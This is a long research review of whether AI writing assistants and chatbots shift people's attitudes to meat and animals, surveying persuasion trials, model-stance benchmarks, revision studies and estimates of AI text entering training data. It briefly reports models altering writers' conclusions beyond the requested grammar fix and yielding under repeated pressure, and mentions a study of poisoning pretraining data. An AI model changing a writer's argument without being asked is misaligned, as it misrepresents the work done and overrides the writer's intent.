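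An older experiment shows that the choice of argument can matter a lot. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) built scripted Facebook Messenger bots that couldn't understand what users typed. Each bot presented 12 arguments for eating less meat, which the researchers had collected from vegetarians. A baseline bot mixed arguments about the user's own health with arguments about the environment and other consequences for the world. A second bot asked whether the user cared more about health or "environment/animals" and gave only matching arguments.

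The researchers recruited 50 meat eaters for each bot and asked them before and after the chat whether they would consider eating less meat, on a five-point scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would". Intentions rose by an average of 0.64 points with the matching bot and 0.20 with the baseline bot. In a second version, the bots kept asking "Why do you eat meat then?" whenever the user agreed with an argument. Many users found this irritating, and the gains fell to 0.44 and 0.10.

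Of the 50 people who used the first matching bot, 28 became more willing to cut down, compared with 12 of the 50 who used its baseline version. Ten people became less willing after talking to the baseline bots, and nobody did after talking to either matching bot.

With either of the first two bots, users disagreed with about 3.5 of the 12 arguments. So disagreement doesn't explain why the irrelevant arguments failed. People agreed with them and carried on as before. The same could happen in co-writing, where people often accept a sentence because they see nothing wrong with it. A meat eater might leave a suggested sentence about deforestation in her post and be no more inclined to eat less meat.

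Because the bots grouped animals and the environment together, we can't tell from the experiment how well arguments about animal welfare work on their own. The experiment also had no group that skipped the chat, so we don't know how much intentions would have risen just from answering the question twice.

*Should I go vegan* (Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in conversations about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to become vegan. People perceived GPT-4 as more persuasive and more empathetic, although the human persuaders were better at finding out about the person they were talking to. Perceiving GPT-4 as more persuasive doesn't mean that people changed their minds, and people who change their minds may not change their diets.

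In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents*, Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues (2025) used models in place of human participants. They ran 400 conversations in which one model tried to persuade another to eat less meat. The second model played either an open-minded younger woman in a city or a conservative older man in the countryside. The simulated man at first became less willing to cut down, then more willing from about the third round.

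This is weak evidence about people. The simulated attitudes and intentions were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.96), which the authors say is unusual in real data and may come from using two such extreme characters. They also expect people to be harder to persuade than chatbots, because developers train chatbots to be agreeable. They propose using the method to choose messages to test on people later, which seems sensible.

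### From attitudes to behaviour

None of these experiments measured what people ate. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that hypothetical intentions can be unreliable predictors of what people do. Ahnert and colleagues cite an average from earlier research, in which intentions accounted for only 28% of the variation in health behaviour.

The largest experiment to measure real actions includes animal welfare as one of its topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 14,779 UK adults to one of eight real petitions. Some talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign, while a control group talked with a model about a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate website.

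The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The results were fairly consistent across the petitions in the first study. In the second, the large increase in signing came with only a modest increase in support for the petition, of 0.15 standard deviations.

However, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with the effect on petition signing (r = 0.05). With only 15 points, a true correlation of 0.5 would still be compatible with that result, so the two effects may be related. But the researchers also found that attitudes moved mainly among people who didn't support the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who did. If that holds for animals, the same assistant might make an indifferent person more sympathetic without changing what she does,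 and get someone who already dislikes factory farms to act.

Giving up meat means eating differently several times a week, though, which is harder than spending a minute signing a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues name dieting among the harder behaviours that still need testing. Research that doesn't involve AI is discouraging. *Testing a novel multicomponent intervention to reduce meat consumption in young men* describes an earlier experiment in which participants learned that meat-eating is typical of people who favour social hierarchy. Those who rejected hierarchy became more negative about eating meat, but three weeks later their consumption hadn't changed.

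*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary of a meta-analysis of randomised trials, concludes that no message or method is yet a well-validated way to reduce consumption of meat and animal products. Consumption of red and processed meat seems easier to reduce. But if people replace beef with chicken and fish, more animals may suffer, because it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. Persuading people to eat less red meat for their health or the climate could therefore serve those goals and still be bad for animals.

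### How long does a shift last?

In the co-writing experiments, nobody knows. PsyPost notes that the 2026 study, too, measured only short-term effects.

Attitude changes from conversations with AI can last a week or longer. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo study, had people discuss legal kidney markets and free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Most of the changes remained a week later. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports evidence of effects on voters that lasted more than a month.

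I would be less confident that a shift against meat would last. Few people come across a kidney market in an ordinary week, so little happens to reverse a new opinion about one. But someone who comes to think worse of meat will probably be offered some within a day, and then she has to change what she eats or find a reason not to. A shift in favour of meat wouldn't force that choice.

How long the shift lasts also depends on what caused it. If a writer learned a fact about pigs, her new view could last as long as she remembers the fact and finds it relevant. If the assistant only made one side's reasons easier to recall, the effect could fade as soon as something reminds her of the other side. This second explanation, called biased scanning, fits the co-writing results best. It is also one of the explanations under which a lasting change is less likely, unless the assistant prompts her again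 the next day.

### Conversation and co-writing

Results from chatbots may not apply to writing assistants. In a conversation, attitudes seem to shift largely because of the information people receive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, the versions of the conversation from which people said they learned more also tended to change attitudes more (r = 0.87). A chatbot can give a long answer and respond to an objection, whereas an inline assistant offers a sentence or two at the cursor without explanation, so it may well have less effect on someone with firm views about meat.

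Autocomplete could also have more effect on attitudes about meat. A meat eater can use all her justifications when she argues with a chatbot, but she may not bother when autocomplete suggests half a sentence.

In the two experiments that measured changes in people's views or intentions about meat, the shift was away from meat, the direction that habit and the four Ns should resist most. An assistant that favored meat would be helping writers defend what most of them already do, and these experiments provide very little evidence about how far it could move them.

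## Which way do ordinary assistants push text about animals and meat?

Which way assistants push text seems to depend on what someone is writing. When a question is openly about how people treat animals, current models usually express some concern for the animals. When the subject is dinner, they mostly follow custom, which includes meat. When they revise an argument, they tend to shift it away from the position the writer chose, sometimes by leaving it with no position.

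Unlike the models in the co-writing experiments, these models were not told which side to take. The evidence on their stance is about animals, but the evidence on how they revise text comes from essays about money and self-driving cars.

### Recognising speciesism and condemning it

*Speciesism in AI* tested 17 models on 1,003 short statements, each in the voice of someone who uses animals or approves of using them. More than half are about meat, and most of the rest are about hunting, fur or leather. One speaker loves a new pigskin jacket, and another finds goose liver so delicious that they don't care how it's made. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements following the researchers' instructions, and three people checked them.

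Each model labelled every statement twice, once as speciesist or not and once as morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers designed all the statements to be speciesist. On average, the models labelled 86% of them as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong.

These two answers are compatible. A model can classify the jacket as putting a person's comfort ahead of a pig's life and still label it acceptable, as most people who own leather shoes presumably would. The test also had no middle option, so mild disapproval had to be recorded as one label or the other.

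No people took this test, so the 34% figure can't show whether models care less about animals than people do. The models labelled 28% of the statements about meat as wrong. Since most people eat meat, a typical person might label fewer of them wrong.

The figure was higher for leather (30%), hunting (38%) and fur (49%), an order that matches how controversial these uses are in Western countries. Among the six most frequently mentioned animals, models condemned statements about rabbits most often (69%) and those about sheep least often (27%). Some of that gap may come from what the statements described, because people use rabbits for fur and laboratory tests as well as for food.

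The share of statements labelled as wrong also varied by model, with 53% for Llama 3.3 70B and 19% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across three successive versions of Gemini Flash, the share fell from 47% to 34% to 30%, so newer models were not reliably more critical. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages may not describe the assistants people use now.

### How models compare with people

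For a comparison with people, the same researchers gave seven models three tests that psychologists had already used on human participants.

On the Speciesism Scale, people rate their agreement with statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to" from 1 to 7, with higher scores being more speciesist. The models scored from 1.8 to 3.3, all below the American adult average of about 3.6.

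The second test described two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs, with time to save only one. The models nearly always chose to save a single person over as many as 100 animals. On a score where 0 means no preference and about 15 means always saving the people, adults had averaged 9.9 against dogs and 12.3 against pigs. No model scored below 13.4 against either animal.

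In the last test, a person and a chimpanzee were dying and there was only enough medicine for one. Human participants favoured the person even when the two were described as having equal mental abilities. The models showed no preference when abilities were equal, and five of the seven chose the chimpanzee when it was the more capable of the two. The researchers tentatively suggest that models give weight to mental capacity rather than to species itself. That would also explain the boat results, if the models treated people as more capable than dogs and pigs.

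The tests are public, and the researchers assume the models' training data included them. A low score on the Speciesism Scale may therefore partly reflect the models having learned which answers look good.

The text-completion tasks come closer to what a writing assistant does. The researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, 59.4% of the continuations went along with the phrase. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, the models objected or refused 95% of the time. Euphemisms appeared in 53.8% of the texts about farmed animals and 22.2% of the texts about the other animals. Justifications of violence appeared in 19.4% and 0.6%, respectively.

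Although the models wrote about dogs and pigs very differently, they showed little preference between them in an extra version of the boat test, with a dog in one boat and a pig in the other. People had clearly favoured the dog. The models might have refused partly because a phrase about killing a dog triggered their training against animal cruelty or illegal acts.

### Models from 2026

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) introduced a test called ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment). It started with 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and urban planning, and has since grown to 115. Another model marks each of the tested model's answers pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply. These include whether the answer considers the animals' interests, avoids favouring some species over others, and cites evidence about what animals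 can feel. A model that refuses to discuss animals scores badly.

ANIMA was called the Animal Harm Benchmark until May 2026. Its developers renamed it because another team's benchmark had the same name, according to the test's documentation, Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*. An older score under that name could be from either test. Brazilek and Dunn used a multiple-choice version of ANIMA in their training experiment.

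The documentation also gives scores for four smaller models from 2025, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 overall. All four scored above 0.9 for avoiding prejudice between species, so their answers hardly ever suggested that a pig deserves less care than a dog. They scored between 0.39 and 0.51 for explicitly considering the animals' interests, which means that about half or more of their answers didn't consider those interests at all.

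*CompassionBench*, an article by the benchmark's developers on the website of Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, describes the 2026 results. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, whereas its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had done worst. The developers think this is because Anthropic, which makes Claude, added a sentence or two about not harming animals to the model's constitution, a document of principles that guides its training. That is only a guess, since other things may have changed between the two versions.

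The article ranks these two models but does not give their scores. It also reports that scores dropped in languages other than English and when concern for animals clashed with cultural or religious practices. An assistant that shows a slant in English may therefore not show the same slant in another language.

ANIMA's scores depend on the models that judge the answers and on its standard for a good answer. *Open Welfare Alignment Evals for Frontier Models*, a funding proposal from CaML, which runs the public leaderboard, lists two small models as judges, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Small models may give too much credit to an answer that merely mentions suffering. CaML also wants models to show more compassion for animals, so someone who thinks animals matter much less than people could disagree with how it judges answers.

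*Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven models in use in May 2026 on a test closer to everyday writing. Each of its roughly 1,088 conversations opens with a practical question that affects an animal but doesn't mention its welfare, such as whether citrus-spray bark collars are all the same or some are worth paying more for. A model then scores the reply from 0 to 1 on how well it brings up the animal's welfare.

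Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.58, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.50, and Mistral Small had the lowest average, 0.37. Averages also varied widely by species, with shrimp at 0.26 and sardines at 0.10. A writer asking for help with a sardine recipe would therefore almost never read about the sardine's welfare.

After the first reply, the models were asked directly about welfare and then challenged for three rounds, for example with the claim that most people don't agonise over this. They held their position best when the animal was a pet (0.60), less well for wild animals (0.52) and farmed ones (0.46), and worst for invertebrates (0.40). Among settings, they held it least well in restaurants and catering. Depending on the model, support for the animal fell noticeably between the first and last rounds of pressure in 29% to 59% of conversations. An assistant might therefore resist less and less as a writer keeps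 defending meat while working on a draft.

These scores are rough. Three experts who scored a sample of the conversations agreed only weakly with one another about the later rounds, and the automatic judge gave scores 0.27 points higher than theirs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the opening questions, which may have favoured Claude in the first round. The ordering of species is more trustworthy than any single score because it appeared in all seven models.

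### Why a model can endorse animal welfare and still suggest chicken

Suppose a food blogger types "For a cosy Sunday dinner, start with". A language model might suggest a whole chicken, which is a likely continuation in the recipes it learned from. Those recipes rarely discuss how the chicken lived, so the suggestion doesn't either. If the blogger asks the same model whether chickens suffer on factory farms, the answer is likely to resemble text by people who discuss that question, many of whom think chickens do suffer there.

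Post-training probably widens the gap, because someone asking how to season chicken soup is unlikely to prefer a reply with a paragraph about broiler sheds. Luong and colleagues partly agree, writing in their marking guide that a lecture on welfare is out of place in exactly that case.

The two answers can be consistent, because helping someone season a chicken doesn't imply a view about farming. The assistant's default matters more when the request leaves the choice of food open, as "a cosy Sunday dinner" does, because the assistant is then the one choosing chicken.

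The most direct evidence on recipes comes from *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025), which gave models 500 pairs of recipes with similar ingredients and asked which recipe in each pair people had rated higher. When one dish was vegetarian and the other wasn't, the models chose the one with meat or fish more often than the ratings justified. The task was to predict ratings, not write recipes, but an assistant that overestimates the appeal of meat will probably suggest it too often.

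Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, studied models' choices rather than their writing. Ten models acted as travel agents for customers who never mentioned animals. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Across the 13 scenarios, picking at random would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%.

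The researchers wrote the harmful option to match the request best, so a human agent who simply gave customers what they asked for might also have scored below 65%. A more informative result came from rewriting the models' background instructions to describe a travel company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects. The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48, though the instructions never named an activity to avoid. Similarly, models scored nearly perfectly on ANIMA when its developers gave them the marking criteria in advance.

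Both results suggest that models can take animals into account but often don't unless something in the text brings animals up. But they may only show that models follow instructions well, as Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge.

The travel study gives some evidence that these defaults come from training text. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but avoided an Orlando marine park only 1% of the time. Across the scenarios, they were more likely to avoid an activity if a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). The total amount of welfare discussion predicted their choices less well. With only 13 scenarios, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the Sunday dinner example, because the web has a lot of writing about the suffering of chickens but far more about how to cook them.

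Measuring expressed opinion can also miss what recipes imply about meat. A classifier that looks for arguments would record a roast chicken recipe as taking no side, or leave it out. Yet a thousand such recipes present meat as the normal thing to eat, and "normal" is one of the four Ns people use to justify eating it.

### Essays that stop taking sides

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* studied argumentative writing. The researchers asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and 55 to use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

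Of the 55 people who had the model, the researchers classed 28 as light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with it. Twelve of these generated none. The other 27 were heavy users. Compared with the people who had no model, heavy users were 68.9% more likely to write an essay that stayed neutral.

That figure is a relative increase. If 40 in 100 essays written without a model were neutral, about 68 in 100 essays by heavy users would be neutral. The difference is statistically significant, though the paper reports p = 0.017 in one place and p < 0.036 in another.

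The researchers chose at random who could use the model, but people decided how much to use it. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness has a good reason to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. This self-selection could explain the whole result. Suppose 18 of the 27 heavy users and 4 of the 28 light users wrote neutral essays. That makes 22 of the 55 people with access, or 40%. This is the rate assumed above for people without a model, so the model would have made no one more neutral.

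A fairer comparison is between all 55 people with access to a model and the 45 without, however much the 55 used it. The light users' essays were similar in overall meaning to those of the group without a model, which included people with firm and less firm views. This is some evidence that the people with firm views did not all become light users. If they had, the two sets of essays should have differed. But overall meaning covers everything an essay says, and stance is only a small part of it.

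GPT-4o, a model from the same family as the assistant, judged whether the essays were neutral. Models often present both sides before favoring one, and a judge could mistake such an essay for a neutral one. Having people label a sample of the essays would be a simple way to check for this error.

The researchers conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey what the writers thought. But the questionnaires, as described, covered people's attitudes to language models, their own creativity and how well the output suited them, so they don't show what the writers thought about money. The heavy users did say that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else, and satisfied writers are likely to publish.

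The topic may also have contributed, because "up to a point" is a sensible answer to whether money brings happiness but a less natural one to whether factory farms are cruel.

### The same essays, revised by people and by models

The second part of the study avoids the self-selection problem. It uses 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Every draft therefore has both a human revision and several model revisions, so no one chose which drafts the models would revise.

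The researchers used software that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction, into an area with no human essays. The shift was largest when the models had to expand or complete a draft, but was still substantial when they were told to make minimal changes or correct only the grammar.

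One student concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the problems, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku was supposed to fix the grammar, but it reversed the conclusion. In its version, the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, and America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

The paper says that such changes of conclusion were frequent, but it gives examples instead of a count. The numerical measure can't replace a count, because it also picks up changes of style, and these were large. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The expert comments seem to have restrained the models, whose revisions drifted further without them. This weakens the possible objection that a model told to fix only the grammar had conflicting instructions, because the comments asked for changes of substance.

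The models' versions of the car essays also tended to support self-driving cars. The models therefore seem to move essays towards a particular position, neutral on money and favourable on self-driving cars, rather than always making them neutral.

Röttger and colleagues found a different shift, towards opinions that look more extreme. The studies' methods may explain the conflict. In theirs, the model had to express a particular writer's view, which encourages a forceful version of it. In the study that asked an open question about money, people could request an essay without giving a view. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, "write a post about factory farming" will produce something balanced, while "write a post saying factory farming is wrong" could produce something stronger than the writer would have written alone.

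### What neutralising would do to two paragraphs about meat

Here is a constructed example. Both paragraphs and both revisions are invented, to show what neutralising does when it happens. This is the first paragraph:

> Factory farms torture pigs so that we can have cheap bacon. My grandfather kept pigs and could tell you which one was in a bad mood. The sows in those sheds can't even turn round. Don't buy the stuff.

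An assistant that neutralises might return this:

> Critics of intensive pig farming worry about animal welfare, including the confinement of sows, while supporters say it helps keep food affordable. Shoppers may want to weigh both when deciding what to buy.

The second paragraph defends meat:

> I eat meat every day and I'm done apologising for it. They're livestock. Feeding us is what they're for, and my kids are healthy because of it. If a pig in a shed bothers you, eat lentils and leave the rest of us alone.

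Its neutral version might be:

> Meat is an important part of many people's diets and provides valuable nutrients. Some people have ethical concerns about how farms treat animals, while others place more weight on health and tradition. What to eat is ultimately a personal choice.

On the scale from −1 to +1, a reader might rate the first original +0.8, the second −0.7, and both revisions near 0. The two ratings would move almost equally far in opposite directions, so their average would barely change, from +0.05 to about 0.

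The writers lost different things, though. The first paragraph stated as fact that the sow can't turn round, but its revision presents this as a concern that critics raise. The other revision removes the grandfather and the only pig described as having a mood. That kind of loss is likely in practice, given how many pronouns the models removed from the car essays. The study also found that people argued from personal experience more often than models did, and readers are most likely to encounter an individual animal in accounts of personal experience.

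The revision drops the second writer's claim that the purpose of pigs is to feed people, and it mentions an ethical objection that he had dismissed. This is a small gain for animals among readers who had never considered that objection. But the revision ends by calling food a personal choice, which is close to his original point that people should leave him alone to eat what he likes. The first writer was arguing that food isn't just a personal choice. She wanted her readers to stop buying something, and a text that takes no side gives them no reason to stop, whereas he only wanted his readers to carry on.

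So a text can score 0 for opinion and still favour whatever people already do. Where custom protects an animal, a neutral text could have the opposite effect. A neutral paragraph about eating dogs that presented both concerns and tradition would be more favourable to the practice than most English-language writing on the subject.

Judging by their measured stances, real assistants are more likely to move text towards the view that eating animals is acceptable and farmers should treat them better than towards the exact middle. An assistant with that stance would soften both originals, but it might keep the sow's crate as a problem for farmers to solve. Its revisions would score somewhat above 0, and a writer who started at 0 would move slightly towards concern for animals.

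Researchers could test this the way they tested the car essays. They would need opinion pieces about factory farming and meat written before ChatGPT, a few current models to revise them, and human readers to judge which side each revision takes.

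## How much model-influenced text gets back into training data?

In August 2026, about a quarter of crawlable web pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share in training data may be much lower, because developers discard most crawled pages and mix the rest with older text. Neither share measures how many opinions about animals a model has influenced.

### Counting AI text on the web

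The estimate of a quarter comes from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, and ran the rest through detectors, which are programs that look for statistical patterns typical of AI text.

Detectors flag some pages that people wrote and miss some that models wrote. To measure the false alarms, the researchers used web snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text, so almost every flag had to be wrong. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those snapshots. As a check, they ran a commercial detector from the same company on 20,100 of the old pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these, and the commercial detector flagged two others.

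The researchers tested how often Open Pangram misses AI-generated text by using texts they knew came from models. It detected about 72% of the fully AI-generated English texts that it hadn't been trained on.

Suppose 240 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text. A detector with these error rates flags 173 of the 240 and 34 of the other 760, for a total of 207. The flags alone would put the share at 21% instead of 24%, but anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the correct total of 240. Visokay and colleagues made this correction with a statistical model that allows the error rates to vary by language, length and type of site, then weighted the results to match the whole crawl.

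The estimated share for August 2026 is about 24%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The growth varied by language and type of site. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. The researchers also ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many others link to it and how important those others are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group. The two least central groups, made up mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the overall increase.

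The interval around 24% is probably too narrow. The test texts came from older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may be harder to detect. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used an open detector called Binoculars to look for websites made up mostly of machine text. This method identified nearly all of the test sites from 2025, but none of those He and Govindan generated with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars as their second detector, but it was barely better than chance on real web pages, so their estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram.

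The model allows for changes in Open Pangram's accuracy since 2022. But the number of flags would fall whether the detector had become worse at catching AI text or the web contained less of it, so the model has to assume that the change in accuracy was small. If Open Pangram now misses many more pages than it did in the tests, the true share is higher than 24%.

### Why other estimates range from 10% to 50%

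The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of English pages collected in July 2026, and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive and also found a share of about 35%, for websites newly published by mid-2025. The highest estimate, about 50% of online articles, is from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies get found online.

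| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawlable pages in any language with any AI writing or editing, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages flagged by a detector, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text, mid-2025 | 35% |
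| Graphite | New English articles and lists that are mostly AI-generated, early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in early 2026 whose text is mostly machine-made | 21% |

Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages. A crawl contains pages from every year of the web, and a page last edited in 2012 can't contain ChatGPT's writing. Leaving out old pages therefore raises the share of model-written text, and counting only articles seems to raise it further.

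The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages is harder to explain, because both teams ran the same detector on Common Crawl pages, one month apart. Pew didn't correct for pages the detector missed, but adjusting for the 72% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate raises its 10% only to about 13%.

Most of the gap must therefore come from how the teams used the detector. According to its notes on methods, the Pew Research Center flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study. This suggests Pew set a stricter threshold, which would also make it miss more AI text. Pew's version of each page probably included menus and other text that the other team removed, and Pew doesn't mention excluding very short pages. Nobody has worked out how much each difference matters, so the plausible range for English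 pages is about 10% to a third.

Graphite's estimate of the AI-generated share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported this as a sign that AI writing had levelled off, while Visokay and colleagues found that its growth had sped up. Both can be true, because Visokay and colleagues measured the AI share of all pages, not just new ones. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 100 pages a year, half of them AI-generated, the AI share of all pages is 4.5% after one year and 8.3% after two.

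In that example, though, the share rises more slowly in the second year than in the first. For growth to speed up, people must also be publishing more, replacing old pages, or using AI for pages that aren't articles. There is some evidence that people are replacing old pages. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and the later pages looked clearly more machine-written on 14% of them.

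### What a count of pages misses

A count of AI-written pages doesn't measure how many opinions they express, because one page can express many or none. He and Govindan found 18 machine-dominated sites that share one advertising account and have more than 290,000 posts between them. The sites cover subjects such as recipes and home life, and one is devoted to eggs. Each site attributes its articles to a single invented author. Whoever owns the sites may have no opinion about hens, but all of the posts would still count as pages of AI text.

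A forum thread, by contrast, counts as one page even though it may contain the views of 50 people. The woman who accepted half a sentence about how farm animals live posted her reply in such a thread. A detector would score the whole thread and almost certainly classify it as human-written. It couldn't reliably classify her reply alone either, because Open Pangram needs at least 50 words.

The studies also differ on whether to count text that AI only edited. Visokay and colleagues count both AI-written and AI-edited text, while He and Govindan deliberately exclude a site if people wrote its text and a model only polished it. A farmer who asks an assistant to fix the spelling in his essay about pigs could therefore add to one estimate and not the other. The assistant may leave his opinion unchanged or reverse his conclusion, as Claude Haiku did with the student's essay on self-driving cars,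 but the detector's score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Light co-writing may be especially hard to detect. Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with current models. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%, but models had produced about three-quarters of the typical text. In the social media experiment, people wrote most of their sentences without help, so a detector would probably miss more of their posts.

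Estimates of the amount of AI text can overstate how much text expresses model-influenced opinions, because they include egg recipes and corrected spelling. They can also understate it, because they leave out what people write themselves after a model has changed their minds.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted websites were on average 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment (0.70 against 0.34). This doesn't show that AI makes writing about animals more positive, because businesses use AI to describe what they sell, and a page selling dog beds is positive whoever writes it. A fair comparison would need AI and human pages on the same subjects. If the pattern did hold for writing about animals, angry posts about slaughterhouses would become a smaller share of what a crawler collects.

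### From crawl to corpus

FineWeb, a large open corpus built from Common Crawl, is a useful example of what happens to a page after a crawler copies it. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus built on top of it, lists the steps:

1. A program extracts the main text from the page's code.
2. Filters remove pages on a blocklist, pages that don't appear to be in English and pages with too much repetition.
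3. Another program removes near-copies of the same text within each snapshot.
4. Further rules remove text that doesn't look like normal prose.

These rules can be crude. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) cites a rule that deletes every line containing "javascript", which can remove good text along with error messages. It also notes that there is no universal standard for high-quality data, so a post about pigs might pass one developer's filters and fail another's.

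He and Govindan put about 50 million crawled pages through a similar series of filters. Most pages failed because they had too little English text; only 32% had at least 200 tokens of it (a token is a word or part of one). A quality filter designed for training data reduced the share to 27%, and removing pages that mostly repeated other pages on the same site reduced it to 21%. The forum reply is short, but it could pass the filters as part of a long thread.

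Some developers are much more selective. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens that a classifier rates as educational. The classifier was trained on ratings from a Llama 3 model, so a language model's ratings already help determine the training data for later models. The classifier would probably score an encyclopedia article about pig farming higher than an argument about a relative's pigs.

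The filters for Dolma 3, another open corpus, use a different quality threshold for each topic. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) ran captured test text through a reconstruction of these filters, and 5.5% survived. The test text wasn't typical of forum posts, so forum posts may survive at quite a different rate.

The steps listed for FineWeb check how text looks, and none checks whether a person wrote it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of machine-made nonsense in FineWeb that the language filter had accepted as English with 98.5% confidence. FineWeb discarded about 97% of such pages, but ordinary AI prose has complete sentences, normal punctuation and few repeated lines, so it should pass much more easily. Judging from how the filters work, it may even pass more easily than the average page written by a person.

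Removing near-copies doesn't solve this either, because a model can write thousands of posts about eggs without repeating its wording.

A developer could add an AI detector, but a good one is expensive. Checking 1,320 pages with Pangram's commercial detector cost He and Govindan about $100, and it classified all of them correctly. At that price, checking the 1.6 billion pages in an average crawl that have enough text would cost about $120 million. A large company could presumably negotiate a lower price or build its own detector. A developer could also limit the problem by using older crawls.

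### Old text and favoured sources

Many corpora include a lot of older text, which lowers their AI share. At the growth rates Visokay and colleagues report, a corpus drawn equally from every snapshot since January 2019 would have AI text on roughly 6% of its pages before filtering, rather than 24%. FineWeb's method probably lowers the share further. It removes near-copies only within a snapshot, so a page online since 2015 can enter again with each new crawl and has had far more chances to do so than the woman's reply.

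Developers also give some sources extra weight. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. If a developer favours well-connected sites, the AI share of the corpus should be closer to the 11.6% on the most central sites than to the 27.5% on the least central. A preference for recent text would raise the AI share.

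We can't do this calculation for the models most people use. The system card published with Anthropic's Claude 4 in 2025 lists training data from public web pages, other companies, users who had opted in, and Anthropic itself, which generated some of its own, but it doesn't give the amount from each source. Outsiders can examine FineWeb page by page, but they have to infer what a closed company's filters let through.

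### The second route, through users' accounts

Conversations with an assistant can also reach training data without appearing on the web. At the end of 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off, and Anthropic asked people with personal Claude accounts to choose whether it could train on theirs. Neither company trained on business customers' data by default. A meat company's advertising drafts would therefore normally reach training data only if the company published them, while a home cook's questions might reach it directly.

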